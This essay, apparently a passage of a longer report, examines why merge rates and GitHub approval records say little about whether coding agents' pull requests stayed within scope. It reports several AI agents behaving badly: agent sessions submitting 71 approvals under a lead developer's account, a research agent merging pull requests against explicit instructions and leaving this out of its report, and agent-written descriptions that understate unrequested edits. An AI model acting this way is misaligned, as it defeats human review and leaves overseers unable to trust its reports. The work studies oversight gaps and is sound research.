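| Bootstrap | 9,259 | 3.3 | 42.7% |
| Electron | 25,669 | 2.8 | 38.9% |
| Visual Studio Code | 47,094 | 2.8 | 38.4% |
| React | 12,836 | 2.6 | 35.3% |

In these projects, 35% to 65% of merged pull requests therefore had steps that a squash merge would hide. Not all of those steps were rework. A developer may open a pull request that already has several commits, and a commit may just bring the branch up to date with the main branch.

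Işık and colleagues compared pull requests with their issues in Transformers, the project at the top of the table. If they looked at the merged versions, their count of unrelated changes leaves out any that reviewers had already removed, so contributors would have submitted more than they counted.

### How often merged agentic pull requests show rework

Somebody has to read the pull request itself to find out what happened before a merge. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) did this by hand for 717 cases.

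They began with 11,048 closed agentic pull requests from AIDev, all in projects with at least 500 stars. They removed 1,249 that they describe as reviewed only by bots, then drew a sample of 364 merged and 353 rejected pull requests from the remaining 9,799. Two of four annotators independently classified each case from its comments, check results and commits, and they resolved disagreements by discussion. For the rejected cases they looked for the reason, and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. For the merged cases they looked for signs of rework:

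| Agent | Merged cases | Agent revised after feedback | Reviewer added commits | No visible rework | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 167 | 0 | 1 | 165 | 1 |
| Devin | 107 | 14 | 11 | 74 | 8 |
| Copilot | 49 | 13 | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| Cursor | 33 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| Claude Code | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| All | 364 | 28 (7.7%) | 28 (7.7%) | 288 (79.1%) | 20 (5.5%) |

Reviewers thus visibly shaped 56 of the 364 merged pull requests, or 15.4%. Peralta and colleagues report that these reviewers commonly dealt with missing tests, the setup of automated checks and the project's conventions, and less often with the core of the change. Most of this sounds like adding what the agent had left out, which would make the agent's first submission "missing" in the four-way classification. But the researchers did not record whether reviewers had also removed anything.

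Rework was visible in 59% of Copilot's merged pull requests and 23% of Devin's, but in only 3% of Cursor's and 0.6% of Codex's. The overall figure of 15.4% therefore depends heavily on how many Codex pull requests are in the sample, and would be 28% without them.

The selection of cases probably exaggerates Copilot's lead. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report the same total of 6,774 merged pull requests from AIDev before any such filter. A comparison of the two papers shows that the filter removed 589 of Copilot's 1,428 merged pull requests and six of Cursor's, but none from the other three agents. People probably did not comment on all 2,834 of Codex's merged pull requests, so the filter seems to have kept those with no comments at all. Copilot's cases would then come mostly from pull requests that people had discussed, while Codex's would include many with no discussion. But even if none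 of the 589 removed pull requests involved rework, Copilot's rate would still be about 35%.

Another likely reason is that people correct the agents in different places. Maintainers who assign Copilot an issue respond to its pull request in public, whereas developers who run Codex, Cursor or Claude Code themselves can correct the agent before anything reaches GitHub. Developers often made such corrections in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. If a developer types "undo the rename" before opening the pull request, the correction leaves no commit, comment or force-push event on GitHub. Codex's 0.6% is therefore weak evidence that its users rarely had to correct it.

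### Why another study found that 45% had been revised

Watanabe and colleagues reported a much higher figure for Claude Code. Of 475 merged pull requests, they classed 214 (45.1%) as revised before merging. The share for human developers' pull requests was 41.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the typical revised Claude Code pull request, the later commits changed almost as many lines as the original submission had.

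The gap between 45.1% and 15.4% arises largely because the two studies counted different things. Watanabe and colleagues treated a pull request as revised if it had more than one commit. Peralta and colleagues looked for an agent's revision after feedback, or for commits by a reviewer. The samples also differ, and the hand-coded one contains only eight merged Claude Code pull requests.

Cynthia and colleagues used a third definition, counting a pull request as modified if a developer added a commit after the agent's first submission. This was true of 23.5% of accepted pull requests from peripheral developers and 28.3% of those from core developers, who do most of a project's work. The two groups together had 1,653 modified pull requests out of 6,819, or 24%, but where the paper describes its method, the number is much larger, 4,339. They also treated every commit without an agent's marker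 as a developer's. Since Codex rarely marks its commits, some of the modifications counted as developers' may have been Codex's own.

The date-parsing pull request shows how the three definitions come apart:

| What happens before the merge | More than one commit? | Developer commit after the agent's submission? | Visible feedback and revision, or reviewer commits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opens the pull request with three commits, and nobody changes anything | Yes | No | No |
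| Reviewer adds commits that remove two edits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer asks for the removal, and the agent adds a commit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reviewer asks for the removal, and the agent amends its only commit | No | No | Yes, if the annotator connects the comment with the force-push |
| Developer corrects the agent in the terminal before it opens the pull request | No | No | No |

A commit count can overstate how much correction an agent needed if the agent commits often, and it can miss rework that somebody folded into the original commit. It also doesn't show who did the work. Watanabe and colleagues describe many of the revisions as the work of human reviewers, but Claude co-authored 298 of the 873 revision commits, across 41.1% of the revised pull requests.

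Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked at authorship directly, excluding Codex. In 54.1% of 3,940 merged pull requests, every commit carried an agent's marker. The other 45.9% had at least one unmarked commit, a share close to the Claude Code figure, though the two measure different things. For Devin alone the share was 43%, while annotators had found reviewer commits in 10% of Devin's merged cases. Some unmarked commits may be an agent's own work, and others may come from the developer who started the agent or from someone merging recent changes into the branch. An unmarked commit is a reason to look at a pull request more closely, but it does not show that anyone corrected the agent's scope.

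### GitHub keeps many of the commits

One could reply that little of this history is lost. A squash merge puts a single commit on the main branch, but the pull request page still lists the original commits, so anyone can compare the agent's first version with the merged one.

The original commits of many pull requests can still be retrieved, and several researchers have used them. Bock and colleagues got their commit counts for the eight projects from GitHub's API. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues classified individual commits using data that holds up to 30 per pull request, a limit that fewer than 2% reached. In *PR-SZZ*, Bludau and Pretschner (2022) linked pull requests' original commits to the main branch by comparing identifiers and commit messages, to trace bugs to the changes that caused them.

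The exceptions are force-pushed commits, which take extra work to recover, and corrections made before the pull request existed. A larger problem is that a merge rate uses none of this material. It is calculated only from whether each pull request was merged, which is the same in all five rows of the table above. A dashboard that reads the main branch also has the net diff, but in the example the reviewer's corrections cancel out the agent's overreach in that diff.

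Large datasets can make it tempting to rely on merge status without checking commits and reviews. Only the curated part of AIDev, about 3.6% of its agentic pull requests, includes commits and reviews. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had to download the commits, diffs, reviews and comments again from GitHub for the human pull requests they used as a comparison.

The commits contain information that the merge does not. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked which merged agentic pull requests needed a follow-up fix within 30 days. A pull request with ten times as many commits as another in the same project had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, after adjusting for the number of files changed. That result concerns whether the code worked, not whether the agent stayed in scope. To judge scope, someone would have to read what the commits changed, especially what the later ones removed.

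## Merges by the account that opened the pull request

Reviewers can remove an extra edit only if they look at the pull request, and for many merges GitHub shows no sign that anyone did. Suppose the developer who typed "fix it" is allowed to merge changes to the library. The agent makes its four edits on the developer's laptop and commits them under the developer's name. The developer opens the pull request from a personal account, waits for the checks to pass, and merges it.

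In this self-merge, the same account opened and merged the pull request. It merged the new default for ambiguous dates along with the leap-year fix. Nobody else has judged either change, but the pull request counts as accepted in the merge rate, just as it would after a careful review by a sceptical maintainer.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from wavesurfer.js, an open-source audio library. The owner had Codex store a spectrogram's frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it, then merged the 19-line change four minutes after opening the pull request, with no review or comment. The new code checks a stored field that nothing ever fills, so the library still recomputes the frequencies of decoded audio every time. This was a fix that didn't work, but an edit outside the task could have been merged the same way.

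### How often submitters merge their own work

Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, compared the 33,596 agentic pull requests in AIDev's curated part with 6,618 from human developers. Submitters often merged their own pull requests in both groups, but more often when an agent wrote the code (77.51% of merged agentic pull requests, compared with 57.63% of merged human ones).

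The researchers then fitted logistic regression models to see which of 64 features were associated with a merge. These models estimate how much each feature multiplies the odds of merging (the chance that a pull request is merged divided by the chance that it isn't) when the other features stay the same. Among human pull requests, the odds were about 219 times as high when the submitter was also the integrator, the person who completes the pull request. Among agentic pull requests, they were 5,419 times as high.

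A large difference between these odds ratios can mean a small difference in probability. A pull request with odds of 1 to 10 has about a 9% chance of merging. Multiplying those odds by 219 raises the chance to about 96%, and multiplying them by 5,419, a factor about 25 times as large, raises it to 99.8%.

Self-merging is one of six submitter attributes, which also include the submitter's followers and earlier reviews. Yoshioka and colleagues measured the importance of each group of attributes by removing it and checking how much worse the model fit the data. By this measure, submitter attributes accounted for 69% of the human model's explanatory power and 76% of the agentic model's. Reviews and discussion came next, with 7% and 5%.

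Yoshioka and colleagues describe their results as correlations, which do not show that self-merging causes pull requests to succeed. The self-merge feature depends on who completed the pull request, so its value is settled only when somebody makes the decision that the model is meant to predict. Anyone able to self-merge also has permission to change the project and probably knows what the project needs. If they dislike what the agent produced, they can delete the branch without opening a pull request. The study also counts pull requests that are still open as unmerged, and those have no integrator yet.

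The agentic figures also depend heavily on Codex, which wrote 65% of the agentic pull requests. A separate model for Codex distinguished merged pull requests from unmerged ones with a score of 0.997, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models for Copilot and Devin scored only 0.775 and 0.810. The size of the change and its commits mattered most for Copilot, while reviews and discussion mattered most for Devin. One likely reason for the difference from Codex is that Copilot and Devin do not submit their work from the developer's account.

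### Personal accounts and bot accounts

Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster, and grouped them by whether the agent used a bot account or a developer's account. Copilot, Devin and Google's agent Jules open pull requests from a bot account, so a person normally merges them from a different account. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who runs them.

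| Agent | Account that opens the pull request | Merged fixes | Merged by that account | Merged with no written comment from a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Developer's | 296 | 81% | 264 (89%) |
| Cursor | Developer's | 37 | 95% | – |
| Claude Code | Developer's | 37 | 84% | – |
| Copilot | Bot | 200 | None recorded | 41 (21%) |
| Devin | Bot | 44 | None recorded | 10 (23%) |

Developers merged 306 of these fixes from the same account that had opened them. They merged 209 of the 306 within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no human comments.

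It might seem to follow that projects let agents' work through more easily than people's. But where agents use bot accounts, the opposite can happen. Qi and colleagues collected every pull request opened between January and June 2025 in five projects that receive many from both agents and people, including Airbyte, Cal.com and crewAI. After removing bots and AI-written work from the human group, they had 1,059 agentic pull requests, almost all from Devin, and 953 human ones. They followed both groups through approval to the merge:

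| Step | Agentic | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Another account reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
| Another account approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, among those approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, among those not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |
| Merged by an account other than the author's | 39% | 35% |

Once another account had approved them, pull requests by agents and people were almost equally likely to be merged. Without approval, people's pull requests were five times as likely to be merged as agents', and the author made 88% of those merges. The gap between agents and people disappears if only merges by another account are counted.

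At Airbyte, for example, other accounts approved only 17 of the 162 human pull requests, but the project merged 152, and their authors merged 136 of the 145 that had no approval. The project merged only eight of its 97 unapproved agentic pull requests. A developer with permission to merge can skip approval, while Devin usually has to wait for someone else. Much of the apparent difference between agents and people therefore comes from their accounts' merge permissions.

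This comparison covers only five projects and essentially one agent, but Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in 358 closed performance fixes from a wider set of projects. Those projects merged 40% of the agentic fixes and 79% of the human ones, but among approved fixes the rates were 95% and 94%.

The first row of the table overstates how much attention people gave to the agents' work. In crewAI, 220 of the 283 agentic pull requests have a comment, posted from a maintainer's account, that says a crew of AI agents did the review. In 162 of those, it is the only comment from an account other than the one that opened the pull request.

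A self-merge can still follow a review by someone else. The shares in the table imply that another account had approved the change first in about two in five human self-merges. A self-merge rate does not separate these from self-merges that no other account approved.

A merge from a different account doesn't guarantee that a second person was involved either. If the developer of the date library assigns the issue to Copilot and merges the resulting pull request, the bot's account submits it and the developer's account merges it, but only one person has been involved. In a Cal.com pull request that Qi and colleagues examine, the maintainer who merged Devin's work appears to be the developer who had requested it. Another maintainer had approved that pull request, but it would count as merged by a different account even without the approval.

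### How many pull requests have no recorded review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found no recorded review of any kind on 20,621 (61.4%) of the 33,596 curated agentic pull requests in AIDev, merged or unmerged. This is the most quoted figure on missing review, and people often quote it incorrectly. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite it as the share without human review, but the original study also counts reviews by AI agents, which were the only reviewers of another 7,625 pull requests. The share with no visible human participation was therefore 84%. In both figures, a pull request that somebody approved without leaving a comment counts as unreviewed.

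Peralta and colleagues use a looser definition of human review, which gives the opposite impression. They describe 89% of their closed agentic pull requests as human-reviewed, even though many of these seem to have no comments.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) has more recent data. It covers the full pull request histories of 2,860 projects up to February 2026, over two and a half million pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agentic pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 this had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the figure of about 14% for those opened by humans. The share of projects that merged every agentic pull request unreviewed also fell, from 34% in May 2025 to 13%.

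The newest count covers leading open-source AI projects in May 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that a person other than the author had reviewed 69.6% of merged AI pull requests and 78.4% of other merged pull requests. The share was 21.1% for the 7,651 merged pull requests from what the paper calls automated fleet accounts.

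The results depend heavily on which pull requests a study includes and whose review counts:

| Study | Pull requests | What counts as reviewed | Agentic, not reviewed | Human, not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* | 33,596 agentic, merged or not | Any review, by a person or an agent | 61.4% | – |
| Same | Same | Visible participation by a person | 84% | – |
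| Same, only projects with both kinds | 9,616 agentic, 5,574 human | Visible participation by a person | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, February 2026 | Review by any person, including the author | About 12% | About 14% |
| Same, average across projects | Merged, May 2025 to February 2026 | Review by any person, including the author | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Same, average across projects | Same | Review by a person other than the author | 74.6% | 52.0% |
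| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged in May 2026, 7,442 AI, 31,899 other | Review by a person other than the author | 30.4% | 21.6% |

The third row suggests that the missing reviews have a lot to do with which projects use agents. Where the same project received both kinds of pull request, people visibly participated in about 30% of each kind.

The fall to 12% is reassuring about unread code but less relevant to self-merges, because Agarwal and colleagues count a pull request as reviewed even if its author is the only person in the discussion. When an agent wrote the code, they take the author to be the developer running the agent. These author-only reviews accounted for 40.1% of agentic pull requests in the average project, compared with 21.5% of human ones. Exactly one other person had reviewed 4.6% of the agentic pull requests and 18.7% of the human ones. Most of the improvement came from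 pull requests getting some review instead of none, and only a little came from more people taking part.

Unreviewed merges are also concentrated in a minority of projects. In every month, the median project merged almost nothing without some human review. Projects that did skip review left 69% of agentic pull requests for tests unreviewed, 41% of those for refactoring and 25% of those for bug fixes, compared with between 8% and 14% of human pull requests in each category. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects skip the changes they consider less risky. This may be a sensible use of limited time, but a pull request labelled as refactoring could also contain a new default for dates, which would then be merged without anyone checking it.

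In Yoshioka and colleagues' models, each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of merging for human pull requests but 2.8% lower odds for agentic ones. The researchers think a lot of discussion may be a sign that an agent's work needs correcting. Whatever the reason, a sample of only merged pull requests tends to favor agentic ones that had less discussion.

### Who merges and who decides

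Even when GitHub shows which account merged a pull request, it may not show who decided to merge it. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) reconstructed the histories of 29,585 merged or closed agentic pull requests from AIDev. For each one, it recorded whether a person or an agent made the first commit and which of them merged it.

Bot accounts carried out only 54 merges, or 0.24% of the total. A person had completed a review before 33 of them, so in those cases the bot was only carrying out a decision somebody had already made. The other 21 had no recorded review phase, but some may also reflect a human decision, for example if a maintainer had set the project to merge changes automatically once the checks passed. A bot's name on a merge is therefore poor evidence that nobody examined the change.

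A person's name on a merge is ambiguous too. Chung and Hassan identified agents by account type and by words such as "copilot" or "devin" in the login, so an agent using a developer's account would count as human. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of one financial technology startup, found that agent sessions had issued 262 of 317 merges from the lead developer's account. That is one account at one company, but it shows that an agent can make what looks like a developer's self-merge. Chung and Hassan's conclusion that people keep almost all authority over merges is well supported only if each account's owner is the one using it.

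At least 96% of Cursor, Devin and Copilot pull requests are classified as started by an agent, and at least 95.6% of Codex and Claude Code ones as started by a person. But Codex commits under the developer's login, so for Codex this classification partly reflects whose account the agent used.

Chung and Hassan also found that 76.5% of Codex pull requests reached their outcome without entering a review phase, while 90.3% of Copilot's entered one. They caution that a project's own rules may explain some of this, and in 34 projects that used both kinds of agent, the difference in review partly reversed. Entering a review phase also does not show how closely anybody read the code, because a reviewer who types "looks good to me" after 30 seconds creates the same event as one who studies every line.

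### When the developer who set the task merges the result

One defense of self-merges is that the person who gave the instruction is best placed to judge scope. The developer who typed "fix it" knows whether they also wanted the helper renamed, while a colleague reading the pull request can only guess. The developer may also have followed the agent's edits in the terminal, objected to some, and read the whole diff before opening the pull request. If so, they have already finished their review and open the pull request only to run the checks. In a project with one maintainer, there may be nobody else to ask.

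This is a good argument. It means that a self-merge with no comments is not in itself a sign of overreach, and that the share of agentic pull requests without recorded review can't be taken as the share that nobody read. If a developer did compare every edit with their own request, their merge would be better evidence that the agent stayed in scope than approval from a colleague who never saw the request.

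The share of agentic pull requests that were independently reviewed depends on who counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues point out that one can treat the agent as the author and the developer who ran it as a reviewer. On that reading, somebody other than the author examined 65.5% of agentic pull requests in the average project, compared with 48.0% of human ones. If the agent is only a tool and the developer is the author, which is also a reasonable reading, the same data put the agentic figure at 25.4%.

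But the defence depends on the developer having read the diff, and GitHub does not record that. Two developers might each run the date-parsing agent. One spends twenty minutes reading the diff, decides that all four edits are welcome, opens the pull request and merges it ten seconds after the checks pass. The other opens the pull request without reading the diff and also merges it ten seconds after the checks pass. Both pull requests have the same commits, the same timing and no comments, and each was merged by the account that opened it.

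The time between opening and merging doesn't distinguish these two cases, because the careful reading happened before the pull request was opened. A long delay proves little as well, since the developer may have been doing something else. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median time to merge an agentic pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, which could reflect more reading or just more waiting. The owner of wavesurfer.js had four minutes to read 19 lines, which was easily enough, so they may have read the lines and still missed the mistake.

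Readers also miss changes in behaviour. Qi and colleagues rebuilt 30 merged performance fixes and ran the code from before and after each fix on newly generated inputs. In 14 of them, the fix changed the software's behaviour in a way that its description did not mention. One made a search miss entries that a user had added in descending order. Most of these changes look like mistakes rather than unrequested additions. The researchers chose fixes that were practical to rebuild, so 14 in 30 is not a general rate.

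Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that merged agentic pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a confirmed follow-up fix within 30 days, compared with human ones in the same projects. Either less careful review or more mistakes by agents could explain this. The study does not separate pull requests merged by the account that opened them from other merges.

Even a developer who reads every change may keep an edit they never requested, such as the renamed helper. They could say accurately whether the agent stayed in scope if anyone asked, but the merge only shows that they were willing to keep the result.

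## What an approval covers

Some projects require an approval from a second account before anyone can merge. Suppose the date library has this rule. The agent opens its pull request with all four edits, a colleague of the developer clicks "Approve", and somebody merges it. Compared with a self-merge, this looks like much better evidence that another person checked the agent's work.

How much better depends on what the colleague did before clicking, which GitHub does not record. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* lists what it stores with each approval:

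| Field | In the date example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The colleague's login | Whether the colleague decided, or an agent using the login |
| Revision | The identifier of the latest commit | Which of the changed lines anyone read |
| State | Approved | Whether the reviewer attached a condition |
| Time | When the colleague submitted the approval | How long the colleague spent on the review |
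| Text | Optional, and often empty or "looks good" | Which request the colleague had in mind |

This interface requires reviewers to write a comment when they request changes, but not when they approve. The colleague may have compared the four edits with the issue, the agent's description, or their own idea of what the library needs, or may not have compared them with anything.

### 71 approvals that an agent submitted

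*Who Approved This?* describes a company where even the account field was misleading. Bashi AI, a London startup, builds software that helps credit funds analyse borrowers. Its three engineers are a technical lead, who wrote the study, and two software engineers. The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted to show that a second person had examined every change. Before a change could enter the main branch, it had to pass a test run and receive an approval from an account other than its author's.

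The lead ran many sessions of Claude Code at once, mostly through the lead's GitHub account. One session reviewed the engineers' pull requests, confirmed that the automated checks had passed, and submitted approvals from that account. GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by the lead.

Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the company merged 263 pull requests into its main branch, not counting a bot's routine dependency updates. All 263 had a valid approval from a non-author account and a passing check, both on the exact revision merged. The lead then searched saved session transcripts for the commands that had submitted approvals, and matched them to GitHub's records:

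| Whose approval the merge rested on | Merges |
|---|---|
| An engineer's account, for a pull request from the lead's account | 185 |
| An engineer's account, for a pull request from the other engineer's account | 7 |
| Only the lead's account, with an agent session submitting the approval | 71 |

In 57 of the 71 cases, the change itself also carried markers of an agent's work. An agent had helped write the code and an agent had submitted the approval, but on GitHub it looked as if one developer had approved another's work.

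According to the study, these 71 changes did not necessarily go unreviewed. Sometimes the lead had made the decision and a session only passed it on. At other times the lead told a session to review the change critically and make the decision itself. Nobody recorded which was which, so these are "71 approvals whose decider cannot be established". It is also uncertain whether the other 192 were all human decisions, because the study had no transcripts from the engineers' machines.

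This evidence comes from one small company over two weeks, so it cannot show how common the practice is. But the practice takes no special setup, since an agent that can use a developer's login can approve whatever that developer can. GitHub now also offers an official version, described in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Administrators can let Copilot submit approvals that count toward the number a project requires. The feature is off by default, and they can limit it to certain files. Anyone who counts approvals as human review will have to check whether Copilot submitted them.

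### What the engineers read

The two engineers at Bashi AI also answered questions about how they review agents' work. On a scale of 1 to 5, one gave a 3 to the statement that they had read and understood every changed line, and the other gave a 4. The engineer who gave a 3 explained, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line."

This engineer has review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides what to post. In one pull request, the engineer used this method to find a test that failed in three of five local runs, although the automated checks had passed. But *Who Approved This?* points out that a person who checks an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed. If a review agent judged the new date default reasonable and did not mention it, the engineer would have no finding about it to check.

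The second engineer looks at the tests that agents wrote and watches for overengineering. This is the closest either answer comes to checking scope, but it would probably miss a one-line change to a default. The engineers' manager was running the study, so their answers may be more favourable than anonymous ones would be.

Developers call an approval a rubber stamp if the reviewer gave it without examining the change. Rubber stamps are hard to identify from the outside. On 14 October, one of the engineers approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes. Together they changed 1,325 lines in 56 files. That pace suggests rubber-stamping. Each approval came with a written review of 459 to 870 characters, but review agents draft such texts at this company. The engineer may have studied the changes earlier in the day or only skimmed the drafts.

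A quick approval can also be reasonable. Bashi AI's settings cancelled an approval whenever someone changed the pull request afterward, which happened to 106 approvals between 28 September and 16 October. In 29 of these cases, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with the main branch. The first engineer said that approving again took "close to zero effort" when the diff had not changed. In such a case, any careful reading happened before the cancelled approval, and the approval on the merged revision took almost no effort.

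### Approvals with conditions

On 16 October, just after the study's cutoff, the first engineer approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition". Before merging them, the team had to fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid, which it was tracking in a separate issue. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both pull requests without the fix. The engineer later opened another pull request to make the fix for one of them.

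A reviewer of the date-parsing pull request might similarly write, "Approved, as long as the old date default goes back in." The reviewer has objected to the most serious extra edit, but GitHub still records the review as an approval. The project's rule therefore allows the merge with the new default in place. Anyone who counts approvals without reading them will take this one as acceptance of all four edits.

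*Who Approved This?* recommends that reviewers put conditions in a request for changes instead of in a comment on an approval. That would work if reviewers did it consistently, but approving with a comment is convenient when they trust the author to deal with a small matter.

### When the merge itself is out of scope

An approval covers a proposed change to the code. It does not cover everything the agent does, which can include merging the pull request.

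On 19 August, a research agent at Bashi AI merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third, despite explicit instructions to report back and take no action. The agent's report did not mention these actions, and the team discovered them through a routine query.

The agent overreached by merging the two pull requests, even if every line in them was exactly what somebody had asked for. Both would count as successes in a merge rate, so the overreach would raise a number that people read as a sign of obedience.

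Requiring an approval does not stop an agent from merging against its instructions. Once a reviewer has approved a pull request, an agent with access to a suitable account can merge it. Bashi AI mostly responded to its agents' mistakes with more instructions. Of 45 standing corrections it wrote between 21 September and 8 October, only three were fully backed by a technical mechanism, and 35 were only text.

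Developers who read code carefully do not always watch their agents' actions as closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those, 61% also said they often let an agent take at least one of seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without looking closely at the request. The share among the other developers was 67%, which was not significantly different.

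### What reviewers learn from the description

Even a human approver who wants to check whether the agent stayed in scope usually has little information. In most of the reviews that *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) analyses, the reviewer read the title and description first, formed expectations for the change, and then compared the code with those expectations. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) cites research in which reviewers relied mainly on the description to learn the reason for a change, and a study in which some participants skipped the text and went directly to a changed file.

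Starting with the description is efficient, but when an agent wrote both the description and the code, the reviewer's expectations come from the agent whose scope is in question. An extra edit can then slip through in two ways:

- The description leaves it out. The reviewer of the date-parsing pull request expects a leap-year fix, finds one, and reads the changed line beside it as part of the fix.
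- The description presents it as part of the job. The reviewer reads "improves helper naming and date defaults", finds both improvements in the code, and concludes that everything is as it should be.

*Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 things that reviewers need to know about a change. Recent studies cited in the paper describe five of them as harder to learn from agents' pull requests, including whether the change is necessary and whether the description matches the code. The paper argues that these questions are hardest to answer from an agent's own description, because the agent is reporting on its own work. It also cites a study in which reviewers who could see the prompt behind AI-written code checked the code against it. Reviewers on GitHub seldom have the prompt.

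### How often descriptions and code disagree

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, measured how well agents' descriptions match their changes. They took 23,247 closed pull requests from AIDev's curated part and scored each from 0 to 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part measures whether the length of the description fits the amount of code changed. The file part measures whether the pull request changes the kinds of files, such as tests, that the description mentions. The task part measures whether the wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix".

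To choose a cutoff, two of the researchers read 600 pull requests and judged whether each description was aligned, partly aligned or misaligned. A cutoff of 0.61 agreed best with their judgements. By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a high mismatch. The rate was 8.7% for Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor, and below 1% for Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

The researchers also sorted 432 partly aligned or misaligned descriptions into eight types. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that were not in the code, 22.0% understated the scope by leaving out significant changes, and 18.8% were incomplete or contained placeholder text. Understated scope is the type that can hide an extra edit. It was the most common problem in mismatched descriptions from Cursor and Devin, and in mismatched descriptions of refactoring.

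The 1.7% figure means that a reviewer who reads an agent's description will rarely find that it describes a completely different change. But for several reasons, it is much weaker evidence about whether descriptions reveal extra edits.

The score is not sensitive enough to understated scope. A pull request with a scope score of zero and perfect scores for the other two parts would get 0.7, which is above the cutoff. Failing to mention changes therefore cannot produce a high mismatch unless it also lowers another part of the score. Failing to mention one changed line would barely affect any of the three parts.

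The method also flagged only 55% of the clearly misaligned descriptions in the manually reviewed sample, and 26% of the descriptions it flagged were not clearly misaligned. If these error rates held for the whole dataset, about 2.4% of descriptions would be clearly misaligned, but the rates may differ because the researchers picked the sample to cover the full range of scores. The 1.7% figure also excludes partly aligned descriptions by design, and a description that covers three of four edits would probably count as partly aligned.

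The study compares the pull request's description with its code, not with what the agent was asked to do. If an agent renames a helper without being asked and reports the rename accurately, its description is still consistent with the code.

Maintainers seem to notice some mismatches, since they merged 28.3% of the high-mismatch pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. But Copilot accounts for much of this gap, because it opened 234 of the 406 high-mismatch pull requests and maintainers merged only eight of those. Many of the 234 were probably unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and "work in progress" markers. Their figures imply that for the other four agents together, maintainers still merged about 62% of the high-mismatch pull requests, compared with just over 82% of those agents' other pull requests.

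### Looking beyond the changed lines

A reviewer who ignores the description and reads every changed line may still lack the information to judge scope. The diff shows that 03/04/2025 now means 3 April, but not which other parts of the library depend on the old reading. It also doesn't show the contributors' guide, which puts the new test in scope.

Farrag looked for signs that reviewers consider code outside the change. A program picked out the names of files, functions and other items in 92,042 comments that people had left on specific lines of agents' pull requests. It then checked whether each item already existed in the project and lay outside the files that the pull request changed. Such items appeared in 6.5% of the comments. In one, a reviewer told an agent to use a utility function from a file that the agent had not changed.

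The true share is probably higher. When Farrag tested the program on a sample, it found only about 59% of such references on agents' pull requests, although about 82% of those it reported were correct. Adjusting for both rates gives an estimate of around 9%.

Still, the study counted only what reviewers wrote. A reviewer who opened every file that calls `read_date` and found no problem would have had no reason to comment. So the study does not show that the other reviewers looked only at the diff, but it does mean that someone studying approvals will seldom find written evidence that a reviewer looked further.

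### Careful review leaves the same record

Many developers say they review agents' work carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% said they compare agents' output with the requirements, and 56% said they inspect diffs. About half (51%) said they step in when an agent changes more than they asked for, one of the three most common reasons for intervening. For pull requests with a lot of AI-written code, 57% pay extra attention to whether the changes are unnecessarily large or complex. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that most initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. Respondents were also more likely to withhold approval from the AI-written ones if they were still unsure.

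The surveys report people's own accounts of their habits, but there is no reason to dismiss them. Careful review does happen, and it catches overreach. The maintainers of celestia-core, for example, did what the surveys describe when they told an agent to limit its changes to the minimum.

Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they sometimes approve agents' code that they do not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Just over half find it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the amount of code agents produce. Even a developer who usually reviews carefully can approve a pull request without reading all of it.

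As with self-merges, GitHub's record of an approval is the same whether the reviewer compared all four edits with the issue or read only the title. A careful review looks different in the record only if the reviewer objects. At Bashi AI, reviewers requested changes on 18 of the 344 pull requests merged between 28 September and 16 October, or 5.2%. For the rest, the lack of an objection could mean that a reviewer looked closely and found nothing wrong, or that nobody looked.

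The comments around an approval do not reliably distinguish the two cases either. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* sorted 11,118 human comments on agentic pull requests and at first tried to separate substantive feedback from process remarks such as "lgtm" (looks good to me), "done" and "thanks". The wording overlapped so much that the researchers merged them into one category, which contained 65% of the comments.

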